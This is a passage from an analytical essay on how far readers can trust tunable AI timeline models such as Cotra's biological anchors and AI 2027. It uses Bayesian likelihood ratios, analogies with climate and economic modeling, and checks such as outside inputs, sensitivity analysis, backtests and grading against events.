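The best evidence in the fourth and fifth rows comes from the AI Futures Project. The fourth row includes its correction for diminishing returns to research, and the fifth includes Kokotajlo's decision in December 2025 to keep the model's median although it clashed with his intuition. He recorded this conflict at the time, so it is stronger evidence that a model can change its author's mind than his memory of Cotra's spreadsheet is.

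The same group has also overridden its models by hand, but it disclosed those adjustments, so readers can see where it relied on judgment instead. An undisclosed change that canceled out an inconvenient correction would be real evidence of tuning, but none of the critics in these exchanges has presented one.

There is little evidence either way on whether Cotra's intuition came before the parameters in her 2020 forecast. She named no occasion on which the model overturned her expectations, and its result supported the assumption her employer was already acting on. But no one has shown that she replaced a value because she disliked the date it produced. Reviewers saw drafts from early 2020, and comparing those with the published version would be a better test than anyone's recollection.

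## When a tunable model adds evidence to its author's judgment

Readers usually have to decide how far to trust a model without knowing whether its author tuned it. In Bayesian terms, a model's date is evidence about when TAI will arrive only if the model would probably have given a different date had TAI been nearer or further off. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of getting the published date if TAI arrives early, divided by the probability of getting it if TAI arrives late. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the date gives the reader no reason to change her mind, however detailed the model is.

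### How much of the date comes from the author

Suppose an author has a date in mind before she starts, and her open choices pull the result toward it:

reported date = k × prior judgment + (1 − k) × what the independent inputs imply

The number k lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly her expectation pulls the date she reports. If she expected 2050 and the independent inputs imply 2030, she reports 2040 when k is 0.5 and 2048 when k is 0.9.

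A reader who knew k and the prior judgment could undo the tuning by rearranging the formula:

what the inputs imply = prior judgment + (reported date − prior judgment) / (1 − k)

But readers almost never know k. Kokotajlo has said that intuitions play a central role in his models, which implies that k is above zero but not how large it is. An author who tuned a model without noticing couldn't give a figure either. The table shows what a reported date of 2048 could mean if the author had expected 2050.

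| k | Date the inputs imply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2048 |
| 0.5 | 2046 |
| 0.8 | 2040 |
| 0.9 | 2030 |

Agreement with the author's earlier view is therefore weak evidence. If k is 0.9, a reported date within two years of 2050 is compatible with inputs that imply any date from 2030 to 2070. Agreement between several models by the same author is also weak evidence, because inputs that imply dates forty years apart would produce reported dates only four years apart. The AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates in August 2026, but the same few people had chosen the inputs to all three. The agreement would have been more convincing if the methods had come from three groups that had never seen each other's forecasts.

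A high k isn't always a fault. A forecaster who wants the most accurate date should combine what she already believed with what the inputs imply, and give more weight to whichever is more precise. If the two rest on separate information, with standard deviations sₚ for her prior judgment and sₓ for the inputs, the best weight is

k = sₓ² / (sₓ² + sₚ²)

If the standard deviation is 10 years for the prior judgment and 30 for the inputs, k is 0.9 and 2048 is a sensible forecast. But it is misleading to present that forecast as the result of the inputs. A reader who wanted evidence independent of the author's opinion would have learned more from the 2030 estimate and its wide margin of error.

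### Results the author did not expect

Tuning weakens some results much more than others. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of TAI before 2040. An untuned model has a 70% chance of giving a date before 2040 if TAI will arrive by then, and a 30% chance if it won't. The author expects a date before 2040, and if she tunes the model, she gets one whether or not TAI will arrive by then. The table gives the reader's probability of TAI before 2040 after seeing the model's date.

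| Chance that the author tuned | Model's date is before 2040 | Model's date is later |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 57% | 30% |
| 90% | 51% | 30% |

If the author probably tuned her model to match her expectations, a date she expected gives the reader little evidence. An unexpected date is equally strong evidence however much the reader suspects tuning, because a tuned model would not have produced it. By this reasoning, the AI Futures Project's move to later dates in December 2025, which made its best-known forecast look too early, was better evidence than an equal move toward 2027 would have been.

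But readers have to know what date the author expected. They also have to consider whether the author had come to welcome the surprising date, for instance because people around her had changed their views.

### Using the same evidence twice

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem. A theory predicts a result if its builders did not use that result, and accommodates it if they built the theory to fit it. Many scientists infer that data used to build a model can't also count as evidence for it, because that would double-count the data.

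Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that Bayesian reasoning supports no such rule. They start from a family of models, such as all straight lines with a slope and a height still to choose. To calibrate the family, a scientist compares its members by how probable each makes the data, which already confirms some members over others. The same data can also favor one family over another, because the probability of the data under a family is an average over its members:

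P(data | family) = sum over members of P(data | member) × P(member | family)

A family of models gains support if its members fit the data better on average, or if the members that fit were the more plausible ones beforehand. Steele and Werndl find that climate scientists already reason this way. For example, Harvey and Kaufmann compared models that include both natural and human influences on the climate with models that include only human ones. They used the same temperature records to halve the plausible range for the effect of aerosols (small airborne particles) and to conclude that only models with both influences performed well.

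The averaging also penalizes flexibility. Suppose one family of growth curves has four equally plausible members, one of which fits METR's time horizons, while a more flexible family has sixteen, two of which fit. The average fit is 1/4 for the first family and 1/8 for the second, so the data favor the first by two to one. A modeler who shows readers only the best curve from the flexible family leaves out this penalty. Steele and Werndl avoid the issue by comparing families with the same number of free parameters, because statisticians disagree about how to penalize complexity.

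The philosopher John Worrall took a stricter view, that data used to construct a specific theory within an accepted framework support that theory but not the framework. For timeline models, the two views often lead to the same conclusion. METR's data can support a doubling time of four months rather than seven, but they provide little support for the assumption that an AI with a one-year time horizon would be an automated coder, because people who reject that assumption expect the same measurements.

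Steele and Werndl defend the reuse of observations, so their argument applies when a modeler fits a growth rate to measured data, but not when she fits her inputs to the date she expects TAI to arrive. Nobody has observed that arrival, so her expected date is an opinion. A good forecaster's opinion is also evidence, but a reader who already knows it can't count it again when the model outputs it.

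Steele and Werndl illustrate this mistake with a detective who finds an expensive earring and some strands of hair and names a rich visitor as the most likely murderer. If he then cites the earring and hair as further confirmation of his theory, he has counted them twice. Likelihood ratios multiply when pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an expert's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of early TAI, which raises a reader's probability from 50% to 60%. If she then treats the expert's fully tuned model as independent evidence of the same strength, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 again and reaches 69%, though she has learned nothing new.

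Authors can make the same mistake when they adjust a model's output to get an all-things-considered forecast. Suppose k is 0.5 and an author averages the output equally with her prior judgment. Her prior judgment then has a weight of 75%, although she may believe it has only 50%. If her prior is 2050 and the inputs imply 2030, her final forecast is 2045.

Readers can also double-count plain facts. Cotra reduced the probability of low compute requirements because nobody had yet built transformative AI. A reader who then shifts her forecast later because AI has not transformed the economy counts the same fact twice.

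The dispute over the general rule isn't settled. In a later paper, *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl call the common intuitions about double-counting too crude and show that the answer depends on which account of confirmation one accepts. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they find that part of the stricter view holds under cross-validation, in which a modeler fits the model to some of the data and scores it on the rest.

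Even correctly counted data can't favor any forecast if growth follows different rules in the future, because past data are then equally probable under every forecast. There may also be possibilities that nobody has described, which Steele and Werndl group under a "catch-all" hypothesis. To decide whether the data support a framework outright, and not only over a named rival, someone has to estimate how probable the data would be if the catch-all were true. Cotra gives 10% weight to a catch-all, "none of these". Yudkowsky objects that people know almost nothing about how much computation AGI takes, which amounts to saying that this weight should be far larger.

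### What climate modelers tune to

Climate modelers tune their models openly, and tuning has a more respectable meaning in their field. A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells that are usually 25 to 300 kilometers across, too large to show individual clouds. Its builders therefore represent clouds with approximate rules, and observations barely constrain some of the numbers in those rules. Tuning means adjusting these numbers until the model's output comes close to selected observations.

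Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, report a survey of 23 modeling centers, 22 of which adjusted parameters to get properties they wanted. The most common target was the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it loses to space. Changing that balance by one watt per square meter typically shifts the modeled surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square meter, give or take several watts, so modelers can change the modeled temperature considerably while keeping cloud cooling within a plausible range.

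Judith Curry (2016), a climate scientist who often criticizes climate models, pointed out that they all reproduce the warming of the twentieth century even though their climate sensitivities (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) differ by a factor of two. The two routes to 2050 in timeline models are similar, because a larger compute gap offsets faster growth. Models with matching results can still give different predictions, and those two would differ by four years if growth turned out to be 10.7x a year.

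In a later post, Curry quoted climate modelers who thought that matching the twentieth-century climate was no longer a useful measure of a model's quality, because a model that failed to match it would probably not get published. If good and bad models both have to pass a test before anyone sees them, passing has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A climate modeler replied on the blog RealClimate that, in his experience, most groups do not tune precisely to twentieth-century trends or to climate sensitivity, though he agreed that they should be clearer about what they do. The survey partly supports him, since only about a fifth of the centers said they used twentieth-century simulations in tuning.

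Climate modelers have two advantages over timeline modelers. They tune their models mainly to match a physical quantity that instruments measure, whereas a tuned timeline model is made to match a person's expectation. Their models also produce thousands of other results, such as rainfall, winds and sea ice, that can be checked against observations. Hourdin and colleagues report that some errors persist however modelers set the parameters, which shows that the models can fail these checks. A compute-based timeline model produces little besides a date for an event that hasn't happened. Models built on time horizons are easier to test, because they also imply what METR should measure next year.

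However, climate modelers were slow to document their choices. CMIP5, a large international comparison of climate models, did not require groups to describe their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suspected that modelers saw tuning as an unavoidable but dirty part of the job, or feared that describing it would help people who reject climate projections.

### When an economic model returns its author's opinion

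Climate economics offers a closer parallel. Integrated assessment models link emissions to warming and warming to economic losses. Governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, calls them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He argues that the modeler has so much freedom over inputs and equations that she can obtain nearly any result she wants, and that the model then makes her opinion look like science. Critics of timeline models make almost exactly the same complaint.

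One of his examples is the discount rate, which sets how much less future losses count than present ones. Economists disagree about it. $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $23 today at a rate of 1.5% a year, but about $2 at 4%.

Another is the function that converts warming into lost output. In one well-known model, a warming of T degrees multiplies output by

1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

Pindyck objects that neither theory nor data supports this shape or the values of π₁ and π₂, and that a modeler could just as well replace T² with T³. Suppose π₁ is zero and a modeler sets π₂ in each version so that two degrees of warming costs 2% of output. At six degrees, the squared version gives a loss of about 16% and the cubed version about 36%. Modelers can't use the experience of small warming to choose between them, much as they can't use METR's early measurements to choose between growth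 curves that diverge later.

Some modelers respond to such uncertainty by giving each parameter a probability distribution and simulating many runs. Pindyck thinks this achieves nothing when the distributions are as arbitrary as the equations. In earlier work he found that three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, implied very different values for preventing it. His verdict is too harsh for timeline models. Barnett and Hobbhahn were right that single growth rates made Cotra's forecast look too precise, and distributions would have corrected that. But when an author chooses a distribution by judgment, simulating many runs doesn't add evidence independent of that judgment.

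Pindyck also sets out the replies he expects from other economists, including Metcalf, Stock and Weyant. One is that all models simplify, and economists use them anyway. Another is that policymakers need some estimate of the social cost of carbon, so even a poor model is better than none. A third is that if policymakers relied on experts instead, those experts would have models in their heads, and it would be better to write the models down.

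He accepts that early models of this kind helped economists understand how emissions, temperature and output interact, and he considers them good teaching devices. But he objects to using them for numerical forecasts, because he thinks the equations add nothing to their builders' opinions. For forecasts, he would rather ask experts directly, perhaps with the help of simple models that outsiders can follow. In the formula, everyone knows that k is 1 for an expert who simply states her opinion.

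The charge carries over better for some inputs than for others. Better data will not settle the discount rate, which is partly an ethical question. Nor will it settle the chance that AI research would have succeeded in its first year, on which Davidson's prior depends. The weights on Cotra's anchors are nearly as hard to check. Growth rates can be checked, because Epoch AI later measured them. The measured rates alone moved the date in Davidson's model by more than five years, and neither Davidson nor Crox had much opportunity to tune that part of the change.

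### Bounds in place of a date

One way to defend a tunable model is to use it for a more modest purpose. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's model. The model treats TAI as the product of one enormous training run based on trial and error, and he thinks developers will almost certainly build it some other way. It also treats computing power as the only major obstacle, when suitable training data may be just as hard to get. He contrasts it with climate models, which he understands to include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature. Because Cotra's model omits factors that are almost certain to matter, he uses it to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could defend, rather than to find the most likely year.

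| TAI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

His case for 2060 is that developers will by then be "swimming in compute" and will have had forty years to solve the other problems. The claim about compute holds unless a modeler chooses quite extreme inputs, so the modeler's expectations can't have much influence on it. Even if effective compute grows 2.5x a year from 2020, it reaches the 10³⁸ FLOP of Cotra's long horizon by 2058.

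The step from plentiful compute to a probability of TAI is less secure, and the numbers Karnofsky uses for it don't come from the model. He says he would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by 2060. He normally translates mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowers this to 50% because he thinks early dates carry a burden of proof.

The bounds are also stronger claims than they may appear. Raising someone's probability of TAI by 2060 from 5% to 25%, the lowest figure Karnofsky could sympathize with, requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than six. A skeptic who thinks the main obstacle is training data or missing ideas can accept every number in the compute calculation and stay at 5%, because she expects the same abundance of compute whether or not TAI is near. The model is strong evidence only for someone who already accepts that compute is the main obstacle.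 It gives people within the 25% to 75% range little reason to move.

The upper limit for 2036 has held up poorly. Karnofsky rejected probabilities above 50% partly because developers could hardly have enough compute by then if the long-horizon hypothesis was right. If effective compute grew 10.7x a year, as in Epoch AI's later data, with no ceiling on algorithmic progress, it would reach 10³⁸ FLOP in late 2034. Karnofsky had other reasons for the limit, including the time needed to collect suitable training data, but his compute argument relied on a growth rate that turned out to be too low. By contrast, faster growth only strengthened his claim about compute in 2060.

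### Learning from the parts of a model

A model can be useful even if nobody believes the date it predicts. An author who writes down her inputs lets readers see where they disagree with her and work out what follows if she is wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland could trace much of the difference between their dates to their different estimates of the time horizon an automated coder needs, which readers could not have learned from the dates alone.

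Building a model also forces an author to make her beliefs consistent. Suppose she thinks TAI will take 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run of 2020, effective compute grows 3.6x a year, and TAI will arrive in 2060. The first two beliefs imply 2042. To keep both the 2060 date and the compute requirement, she would have to believe that effective compute grows only about 2x a year. She has no new observations, but she learns that at least one of her beliefs is wrong. She is tuning the model only if she always changes an input and never considers changing the date.

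Lifland has said that building the *AI 2027* model changed his mind, first toward earlier dates and then somewhat back, and that it was a significant reason for Kokotajlo's move to 2028. He also thought he had probably fitted some parameters to his existing beliefs unintentionally, and he agreed that having so many free parameters is a reason to distrust the forecasts. If the model did change his mind and was also partly fitted to his beliefs, his k was between 0 and 1, so a reader should expect to learn something from the model, but less than its output suggests.

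A reader commenting on titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) drew a similar distinction. He gave some weight to capable forecasters finding early dates plausible and being able to find functions to match. But he considered this a completely different kind of evidence from a direct extrapolation of existing trends, and he would have been disappointed if he had mistaken the forecast for such an extrapolation.

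Another commenter on titotal's critique defended the forecast as a sanity check. He said the forecasters had a broad view of how AI would develop and used the model to make sure that view didn't flatly contradict reasonable assumptions about growth. The first commenter doubted that the check could fail when the forecasters were free to choose both the function and its parameters. His doubt is justified to the extent that false views also pass. If a true view always passes and a false one passes 80% of the time, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and raises the probability that the view is true from 50% to only 56%.

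### Whether a flawed model is better than none

Titotal argues that a model people use to make decisions needs either a strong conceptual reason for its structure or a successful comparison with existing data, and that the *AI 2027* model has neither. He accepts rough models as intellectual exercises, but objects when authors present them as rigorous research and readers change their lives because of them. He also thinks that a more complicated model needs more justification, because each added part gives the author another way to overfit the data or build in the answer she wants. To show how little METR's data constrain the forecast, he drew six curves, each with some argument for how it treats the data. The curves put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never.

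Lifland replied in the comments on titotal's critique that the model was still the "least bad" one available and had influenced his own forecast the most. He would have liked more empirical validation but thought it wasn't yet feasible for many important factors, and leaving those factors out would also have been a modeling choice. Publishing the model let readers see where the dates came from and gave others something to improve. Zvi likewise thought that in several places titotal demanded too close a match with past data.

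Titotal's standard is reasonable for anyone who treats the output as a measurement. But requiring a model to meet it before using the model at all would also exclude most of the alternatives. A person who rejects every formal model still has to act on some view of the future, and her intuition has neither a stated structure nor a record of fitting data. However, if every available model mainly reflects its author's opinion, so does the least bad one. The commenter who had distinguished the forecast from a direct extrapolation similarly said that such analyses aren't graded on a curve.

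Another participant in the debate argued that a poor formal model can do more harm than having none. He cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's. He also cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper that supporters of austerity in Europe used to win arguments before critics found a spreadsheet error in it. Pindyck gives the example of computer models from the early 1970s that predicted economic collapse as natural resources ran out. In his account, the models added little to a simple argument that ignored how rising prices reduce consumption and encourage substitution, but people trusted them because they ran on a computer.

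This harm occurs when a reader trusts the model too much. In the earlier example, the reader starts with a 50% chance of TAI before 2040. If there was a 90% chance that the author tuned the model, a result that matches the author's expected date should raise the reader's estimate only to 51%. A reader who assumes that the model is untuned raises it to 70%, which is 19 percentage points too high. Without the model, that reader would have stayed at 50%, only one point too low. For a reader who allows for possible tuning, the same model is slightly better than nothing.

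Much therefore depends on how authors present their work. Pindyck concedes that an imperfect model might be better than none if economists were honest about its limits, but complains that they often aren't. Lifland acknowledged that the *AI 2027* timelines forecast had not said prominently that it relied on debatable parameter choices as well as on trends. He had perhaps assumed this was obvious, and noted that the write-up showed three quite different forecasts side by side. He hesitated to add a warning because some readers might then dismiss the model entirely, though he wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. Hourdin and colleagues suspected a similar worry among climate modelers. The worry is understandable, but leaving out the warning gives readers less reason to allow for tuning.

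Titotal recommends making plans that work under extreme uncertainty about AI. Critics replied that such plans may not exist in fields like AI policy, where the best way to prepare for AGI depends heavily on whether it arrives in three years or thirty, and where doing nothing is also a bet. Both sides have a point, because some decisions depend on the date more than others. People don't need a model to choose the year if they would make the same choice for any date between 2028 and 2050. If their choice depends on the year, they need probabilities, but those who take them from a heavily tuned model are mostly relying on its author's opinion.

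## Checks that reduce the modeler's freedom

A modeler can make her choice of inputs easier to trust by taking them from other people, settling them before she sees the date the model produces, or showing how much each one affects that date. Modelers and their critics have tried several such checks on timeline models, though often only partially.

### Inputs from people who did not build the model

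Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. A few of its questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the institute put the superforecasters' answers into her spreadsheet and kept the rest of her model. Only 31 or 32 of the superforecasters answered each of the three main questions.

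The table compares their median answers with Cotra's inputs. The last column gives the Epoch AI growth rates that Crox used, converted to the same units.

| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | above $35 million by 2023 |
| Spending doubles every | 8.4 years | 2 to 2.5 years | 9 months |
| Price of computation halves every | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
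| Training requirement halves every | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 8 months |

The superforecasters' median answers moved the model's date from about 2050 to about 2090. Their most aggressive answers gave about 2065, and their most conservative gave a date after 2100. Slow growth in spending made the biggest difference.

Because the forecasters answered separate questions about chips, budgets and image classifiers, they could do little to steer Cotra's model toward a date. The median superforecaster gave TAI a 3.75% chance by 2070, but their inputs implied about 35%. Forecasters who had tuned the inputs to fit their own views would be unlikely to leave such a gap. Part of the gap may come from the tournament's definition of TAI as growth of more than 15% in world output in one year, since the superforecasters gave AGI a higher chance, 13%, by 2070. The institute also thinks they would probably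 have rejected some of Cotra's assumptions.

The gap leaves the modeler with a choice that outside inputs were supposed to remove. If she accepts the forecasters' view on chip prices but ignores their 3.75%, she has decided which of their opinions to trust.

The superforecasters' independence didn't make their inputs accurate. By 2023, the computation a dollar bought was already outside their 90% range, and their rates for spending, prices and algorithms have all turned out too slow. Cotra was closer on spending and prices, although she forecast them about two years earlier, while the superforecasters were closer on algorithms. According to the institute, many of the superforecasters had estimated current training costs and applied a modest multiplier.

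*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, suggests that people with good records might do this because they get quick feedback only on short-term questions. Expecting slow change works well on those questions but may fail over decades. Sempere also points out that "FLOP per dollar" is ambiguous, because it depends on the number format and on who pays whom for the chips. The tournament's question was about retail prices, for example, while Cotra allowed for large companies' discounts.

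Someone also has to choose the forecasters, and different groups give different forecasts. Sempere notes that his own forecasting group expected more from AI than the institute's panel did. In the tournament, the experts' most aggressive inputs gave a 51% chance that developers could afford the necessary computation by 2050, while the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave 32%.

The tournament had no question on how much computation TAI would require, so the institute kept Cotra's distribution for it, along with the structure of her model. The institute warns that the model is very sensitive to this distribution, and that lower requirements would make very early dates possible even with the superforecasters' inputs. Lengthening the halving time for algorithms from 1.6 to 2.7 years hardly changed the results, presumably because Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress limit the total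 gain at either rate.

FutureSearch (2025) provided a similar check on *AI 2027* by putting its own estimates into the same model. This roughly tripled the predicted time until superhuman coders, but it did not test the model's structure.

### Varying every input together

Changing one input at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination, such as Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and its ceiling. A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and divides the resulting spread of dates among them:

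share due to input X = Var(E[date | X]) / Var(date)

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. To calculate the top of the fraction, the modeler holds X at each of its values in turn, averages the dates over every setting of the other inputs, and takes the variance of those averages. If the inputs are independent, any variance in the dates that the inputs don't explain individually comes from combinations of them.

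In Cotra's model, for example, the medium-horizon date with her ceiling is 2043 at both the slow and fast rates. Without the ceiling, it is 2042 at the slow rate and 2032 at the fast one. If all four cases are equally likely, the rate explains 29% of the variance, the ceiling 42%, and their interaction the remaining 29%.

The same calculation works for the basic formula, years to wait = N / log₁₀(g). Suppose the gap N is equally likely to be 8, 12 or 16.7 orders of magnitude, and yearly growth g is equally likely to be 2.5x, 3.6x or 10.7x. Growth then explains 57% of the variance in years to wait, and the gap explains 38%. A modeler who entered growth as a single number would leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

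But she also chooses the ranges. If she drops 10.7x, which few people would have included in 2020, growth explains only 24% and the gap 74%. That result would have been a reason to work on the anchors, although growth was about to cause the larger error. A sensitivity analysis shows which of the modeler's stated doubts matter most, but it doesn't cover values she never considered.

The modeler also chooses how the inputs move together. For its most aggressive and most conservative dates, the Forecasting Research Institute set all the inputs to their 5% extremes at once and treated the results as roughly a 90% range. If hardware, spending and algorithms were independent, all three would be that extreme on the early side only once in 8,000 times. An investment boom speeds up all three, so the true probability is much higher, but nobody has measured how much higher.

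Testing every combination of just two values for each parameter in a 33-parameter model would take 8.6 billion runs, so modelers have to sample combinations. Modelers who already simulate many runs could publish the inputs and resulting date for each one, so that anyone could calculate what share of runs produce a given date.

Even a thorough analysis covers only the model as its builder wrote it. Sampling the inputs of the *AI 2027* model, for example, would not have exposed its mistaken treatment of diminishing returns to research.

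### Running a model on old data

In a backtest, a modeler gives the model only the data available at some past date and compares its forecast with what happened next. This can test the part of Cotra's model that projects how much computation will be available, but not her estimate of how much is needed to train transformative AI.

Titotal ran the time-horizon curves of *AI 2027* backward. One can also run them forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. GPT-5 reached 26 minutes that August. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours, according to METR's chart as reproduced by the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The table shows the horizons that three doubling times would have predicted for GPT-5, five and a half months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for Mythos Preview, 13 months after it.

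| Doubling time | August 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 26 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 4.5 months (Lifland and Jurkovic's median) | 35 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| 3.5 months (trend since 2024) | 45 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| **Measured** | 26 minutes | about 4 hours |

In August 2025 the slow trend looked almost perfect. A few months later it was too low by a factor of more than four, and the fastest trend was the closest. Whoever runs the backtest therefore also has some freedom, because the choice of end date can determine which trend fits best. METR changed its set of tasks between the two results, so the comparison is rough.

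A modeler who tests her model on past data has usually seen the data already. Before the test, she may have rejected curves that fit the data badly, in which case a good fit is to be expected.

### Grading a scenario against events

Predictions about the near future avoid hindsight. *AI 2027* made many, and its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). The overall grade was about 0.65, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but the company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October rather than June.

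The overall grade depended on how the group averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the group considered less informative than AI capabilities, so it averaged within each category first and got between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The scenario's takeoff, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, begins around January 2027, 21 months after publication. Adjusting those 21 months for the slower pace moves the start to April 2028 at 0.58 or May 2027 at 0.84. The group explained its preference, but it could already see the scores when it chose a method.

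Individual grades can depend on the grader too. The scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The group took Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best actual score and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, reports 80% for the same model and 82% for a later one in September, and calls this "remarkably close". Claude Opus 4.1 achieved 19% of the predicted gain by the group's figure and 62% by the review's.

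The grade for AI uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software, was only 17%. One of the graders wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that most of this shortfall came from a lower estimate of the starting level, not from slow progress. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* before METR released the study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and it thinks its forecast arguably got too harsh a grade as a result.

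The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised its grade for the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. The group had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and had begun to grade public and internal uplift separately. Removing outdated predictions is reasonable if the aim is to measure the current pace. But dropping one of the worst results raises the average even if nothing else changes, so comparing the new grade with the earlier one doesn't show how much AI progress sped up. A rule written in April 2025 for choosing and averaging the predictions would have made the two grades comparable.

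A forecast's grade is also more informative when compared with the grades of other forecasts. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest together analyzed a forecasting survey for 2025. Participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by a factor of about two. The scenario seems to have done better, at least on revenue.

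### Whether the grades test the timeline model

Most of these grades provide little evidence about the model behind the dates. The authors wrote the valuations and Chinese policy into the scenario themselves, rather than taking them from the model. The model does predict time horizons, and the pace for those was 1.04. But the group got that figure by comparing METR's results with a typical run among those in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. The pace was 0.66 when compared with the faulty curve on the scenario's website.

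Data that match a run with early dates are evidence for those dates only if runs with late dates would have matched less well, and by the end of 2025 the runs hardly differed. If the horizon is 15 minutes in April 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months, an exponential curve gives 60 minutes after nine months, and a curve whose doublings each take 10% less time than the last gives 65 minutes. METR's March 2026 correction changed some estimates by more than this difference. However, the second curve reaches Lifland's required ten-year horizon three years earlier than the first.

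The exponential and the faster curve separate later. Without any speedup from AI research, the exponential gives a horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026, and the faster curve gives about 16. The group has published two predictions that differ even more. If AI develops at the speed of the scenario, its old model predicts an 80% horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026, and its new model predicts about a year. One measurement could distinguish between these predictions, though the group warns that horizons are becoming harder to measure. It also doubts that anyone will be highly confident by then about whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

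The grade also depends on the kind of task. Naam compared the scenario with data from inside AI companies. In that data, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. By that standard, the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times too long. But the *AI 2027* model predicted performance on METR's kind of task, and Naam acknowledges that its authors expected real work to be harder. His comparison is better evidence against the model's step from a time horizon to an automated coder than against its extrapolated horizons.

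### A surprise in November 2026

A forecast is easiest to score when it gives a probability for something that people can soon measure. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts did this for the speedup of AI progress. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic after an 11-week investigation. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that an internal index of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

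Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives a speedup due to AI of about 1.7x. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7x by November. If METR is right, this counts against the model. The odds favoring a rival model over this one would have risen by a factor of at least five if the rival had given the same event a 20% chance.

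Their response limited one kind of freedom, because no one had to pick new input values by hand. They kept the old distributions for all the inputs, discarded the simulated runs that didn't match METR's estimate, and calculated the date from the rest. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The median date was later when the runs also had to match a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026.

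This method has two weaknesses. The forecast depends on a small and unusual part of the old distribution, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs in Kokotajlo's case. It also assumes that the model's structure is still correct, even though that structure made the result so surprising. The group looked for mistakes in the structure but reached no firm conclusion.

The other weakness is the target, METR's estimate, which 凤凰网 reports ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x under other assumptions. With the same 80%, which is itself a guess, the speedup due to AI could be anywhere from 1.08x to 2.5x. METR also concluded that faster growth in training computation couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the evidence, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

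In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the update but questioned whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. He thought much of the update should have come months earlier, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The surprise extended beyond one model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi noted that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

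### Settling the choices in advance

Psychologists have measured how much damage open choices can do. In *False-Positive Psychology*, published in 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated 15,000 experiments in which the treatment had no effect. A standard test should wrongly report an effect in 5% of such cases. They then let an imaginary researcher make four common choices after seeing the data:

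- which of two related outcomes to report, or whether to average them
- whether to add ten more participants per group if the first 20 gave no significant result
- whether to adjust for the participants' gender
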